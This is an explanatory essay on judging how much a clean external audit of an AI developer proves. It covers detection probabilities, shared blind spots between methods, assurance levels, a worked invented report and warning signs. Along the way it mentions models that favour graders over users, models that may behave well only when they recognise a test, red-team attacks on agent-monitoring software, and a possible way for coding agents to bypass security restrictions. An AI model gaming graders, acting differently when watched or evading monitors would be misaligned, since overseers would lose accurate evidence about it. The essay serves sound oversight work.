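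Evidence about training can also raise a prior. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users tell them to do. This is a reason not to start from a very low probability when Apollo reports on whether training rewarded subversion, although favouring graders' preferences is not the same as subverting the developer.

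False alarms make a clean report slightly less reassuring. If the audit wrongly reported a problem at 10% of the 80 sound companies, only 72 of them would get clean reports, and the 14% would rise to about 15%.

### Where combining methods stops helping

Evaluators can notice more by using several methods. Suppose three methods detect 40%, 50% and 60% of in-scope problems, and they are independent, meaning that a problem one method misses is no harder for the others to find. Out of 100 in-scope problems, the first method leaves 60 undetected. The second finds half of those and leaves 30, and the third finds 60% of those and leaves 12. Together they detect 88%:

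1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 88%

If only 80% of the company's problems are in scope, the three methods detect about 70% of all its problems (0.8 × 0.88). Adding a fourth method as good as the best of the three would raise this to 76%. Widening the scope to 90% would raise it to 79% without any new method. While the scope stays at 80%, evaluators can't detect more than 80% of the problems.

Methods that share a blind spot also find fewer problems together than this calculation suggests. Suppose none of the three can detect a particular quarter of the in-scope problems. To detect 40%, 50% and 60% of all in-scope problems, they must detect 53%, 67% and 80% of the remaining three-quarters. Together they find 97% of those, which is 73% of all in-scope problems instead of 88%. If 80% of all problems are in scope, the share of all problems found falls from 70% to 58%.

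Models that recognise tests could create such a blind spot. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three teams running different tests that it recognises will all get the same reassuring result.

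Evaluators can also share a blind spot because they use the same tools. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) points out that the tools for inspecting agents' transcripts need evaluation themselves. If one team samples transcripts and another searches them for incidents, but both rely on the same AI model to read them, both will miss any kind of deception that the model doesn't recognise. Having people read a small random sample would be a partial check.

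### Which methods suit which problems

The best combination also depends on the problem. This table rates how likely each method is to detect four kinds of problem, assuming that the problem is in scope:

| | Announced visit | Unannounced visit | Observation of routine work | Technical testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capability | Low: visitors learn mainly what the company's own tests found | Low: the model can't change much in a week, so surprise adds little | Low: everyday work rarely calls for the most dangerous abilities | High: evaluators can try the dangerous task, though a model may hide its ability |
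| Weak safeguard | Medium: engineers can explain the design, but can also repair known faults first | Medium: evaluators see whether the safeguard is on that day | Medium: evaluators see whether staff work around it | High: evaluators can attack it and find faults that the company doesn't know about |
| Procedure not followed | Low: staff can follow it for a few days | Medium: old backlogs remain, but staff take more care once visitors arrive | High: evaluators see many occasions and can compare them with earlier logs | Low: drills cover only routine steps |
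| Concealed incident | Low: the company has time to choose what visitors see | Low: staff have less time to hide traces, but visitors must still know where to look | Medium: an employee may mention it in private | Low: tests establish what a model can do, not what it has done |

These ratings are judgements based on METR's tests, the auditing games, studies of how hospital staff behave when watched, and mixed results from announced and unannounced inspections in health care. Someone who expected the evaluator to hold protected logs might reasonably rate an unannounced visit higher for finding concealed incidents.

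Technical testing and observation together are good at detecting three of the four problems. None of the methods is good at detecting the fourth, concealed incidents, for which an outside organisation's records are more useful.

One clean report can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust on different questions. Suppose a high rating means a 70% chance of detecting a problem, a low rating means a 10% chance, and each problem has a prior probability of 20%. After a clean report from technical testing alone, the probability of a dangerous capability falls to 7%, but that of a concealed incident falls only to 18%. A developer that advertises the report as proof of its honesty is relying on tests that were unlikely to detect concealment.

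### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) give readers a shorter way to judge how much an audit could have found. Each level requires more evidence than the one below it and claims to exclude more kinds of error:

| Level | Evidence required | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks or a few months of API access to several checkpoints, with safety filters on and off, plus some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
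| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months of grey-box access, samples of training logs, past incidents, and interviews across several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas, undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Years of white-box access to all models, detailed records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties, and tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
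| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied encryption methods |

The levels differ most in how far auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they check many statements against direct evidence, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A clean AAL-2 report is therefore weak evidence about a company that the reader suspects of lying.

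AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. They suggest that AAL-4, which is for such cases, might one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

Stronger assurance costs more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

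The assessments of 2026 don't match these levels exactly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is as long as an AAL-2 audit and includes training data and interviews, but the approved list of staff and the dispute over scope mean it examines company practices less broadly than that level does. METR's team at Anthropic has access that approaches AAL-3 in some ways, but AAL-3 gives auditors authority to examine any system, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

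The levels also describe an audit's design better than its quality. An evaluator could have everything AAL-2 requires and still look in the wrong places, so readers who know the level should still estimate the four chances.

### Reading an invented report

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a developer's AI agents could do something harmful without anyone at the company finding out in time. The reader's prior is 40%. The developer then publishes a clean report with six lines:

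1. "From 2 to 20 March, we assessed the software that monitors the developer's coding agents." This line sets the scope. The reader knows from a system card that the developer also runs research agents, which do about half of its agents' work. If problems are equally likely in both halves, the chance that a problem is in scope is 50%.
2. "The developer provided 400 transcripts from February." The developer chose the transcripts, and the evaluators do not explain how. A serious incident might be missing from them, or might have happened in January. The reader puts the chance that a problem was still visible at 70%.
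3. "The software caught 57 of our 60 attacks, and the developer has fixed the weaknesses behind the other three." This is good evidence about the software, and the evaluators deserve credit for giving the numbers. But they don't mention checking the repairs.
4. "Staff told us that they review every serious alert within a day." The evaluators could have looked up 30 alerts in the log, and apparently did not. Taking this line with the attacks, the reader puts the chance that the evaluators would have noticed a problem at 60%.
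5. "The developer removed confidential details, none of which affects our conclusions." This is reassuring as far as it goes, but the conclusions are narrow. The reader puts the chance that a problem would have reached the published report at 90%.
6. "We found no serious problems." The evaluators never define "serious", although three of their attacks succeeded.

The detection probability is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 19%. By Bayes' rule, a clean report lowers the probability of a problem from 40% to about 35%.

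A more generous reader might raise the last three chances to 90%, 80% and 100%. The detection probability would then be 36%, and the probability of a problem would still be about 30%. The two readers reach similar estimates because they agree on the scope, and the audit left out half of the company's agents.

Including the research agents would have doubled both detection probabilities. A clean report would then have lowered the probability of a problem to about 29% for the first reader and 16% for the second.

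### Warning signs

Each of these signs should lower a reader's estimate of at least one of the four chances. An honest report may have several of them. Readers can usually check for them in the report or in the audit's published terms.

- The conclusion covers more than the evaluators examined. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make results informative outside the particular settings of a test. A conclusion that names the model, the access and the length of the audit is more trustworthy than one that calls the company "safe".
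- The evaluators found nothing, but don't explain how hard they looked. Readers need the number of attempts, the hours of work and, ideally, the share of planted faults that the evaluators found.
- The developer chose the dates, transcripts or interviewees, or the report leaves out who chose them.
- The report lists no assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include having considered all the important threats, using test tasks that stand in well for real ones, and getting the model to show its full abilities. Outside evaluators can do the same for their own tests.
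- Nobody outside the company has checked its repairs. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI included a possible way for its Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Until an outsider repeats an attack like this, readers have only the company's word that it no longer works.
- The findings have no expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to state what would make each finding lapse, such as a new model or a change to the monitoring software.
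- The developer refused a request without a good reason, and the evaluators drew no conclusion from it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "adverse inference" in such cases, as financial auditing standards do. The evaluators would treat the refusal as evidence against the company, with a fair process for settling disputes.
- The evaluator depends on the developer for money or other business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly, but is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. If an Accenture team and a self-funded nonprofit both gave the same monitoring system a clean report, the nonprofit's would deserve more weight, provided that it had similar access and skill.
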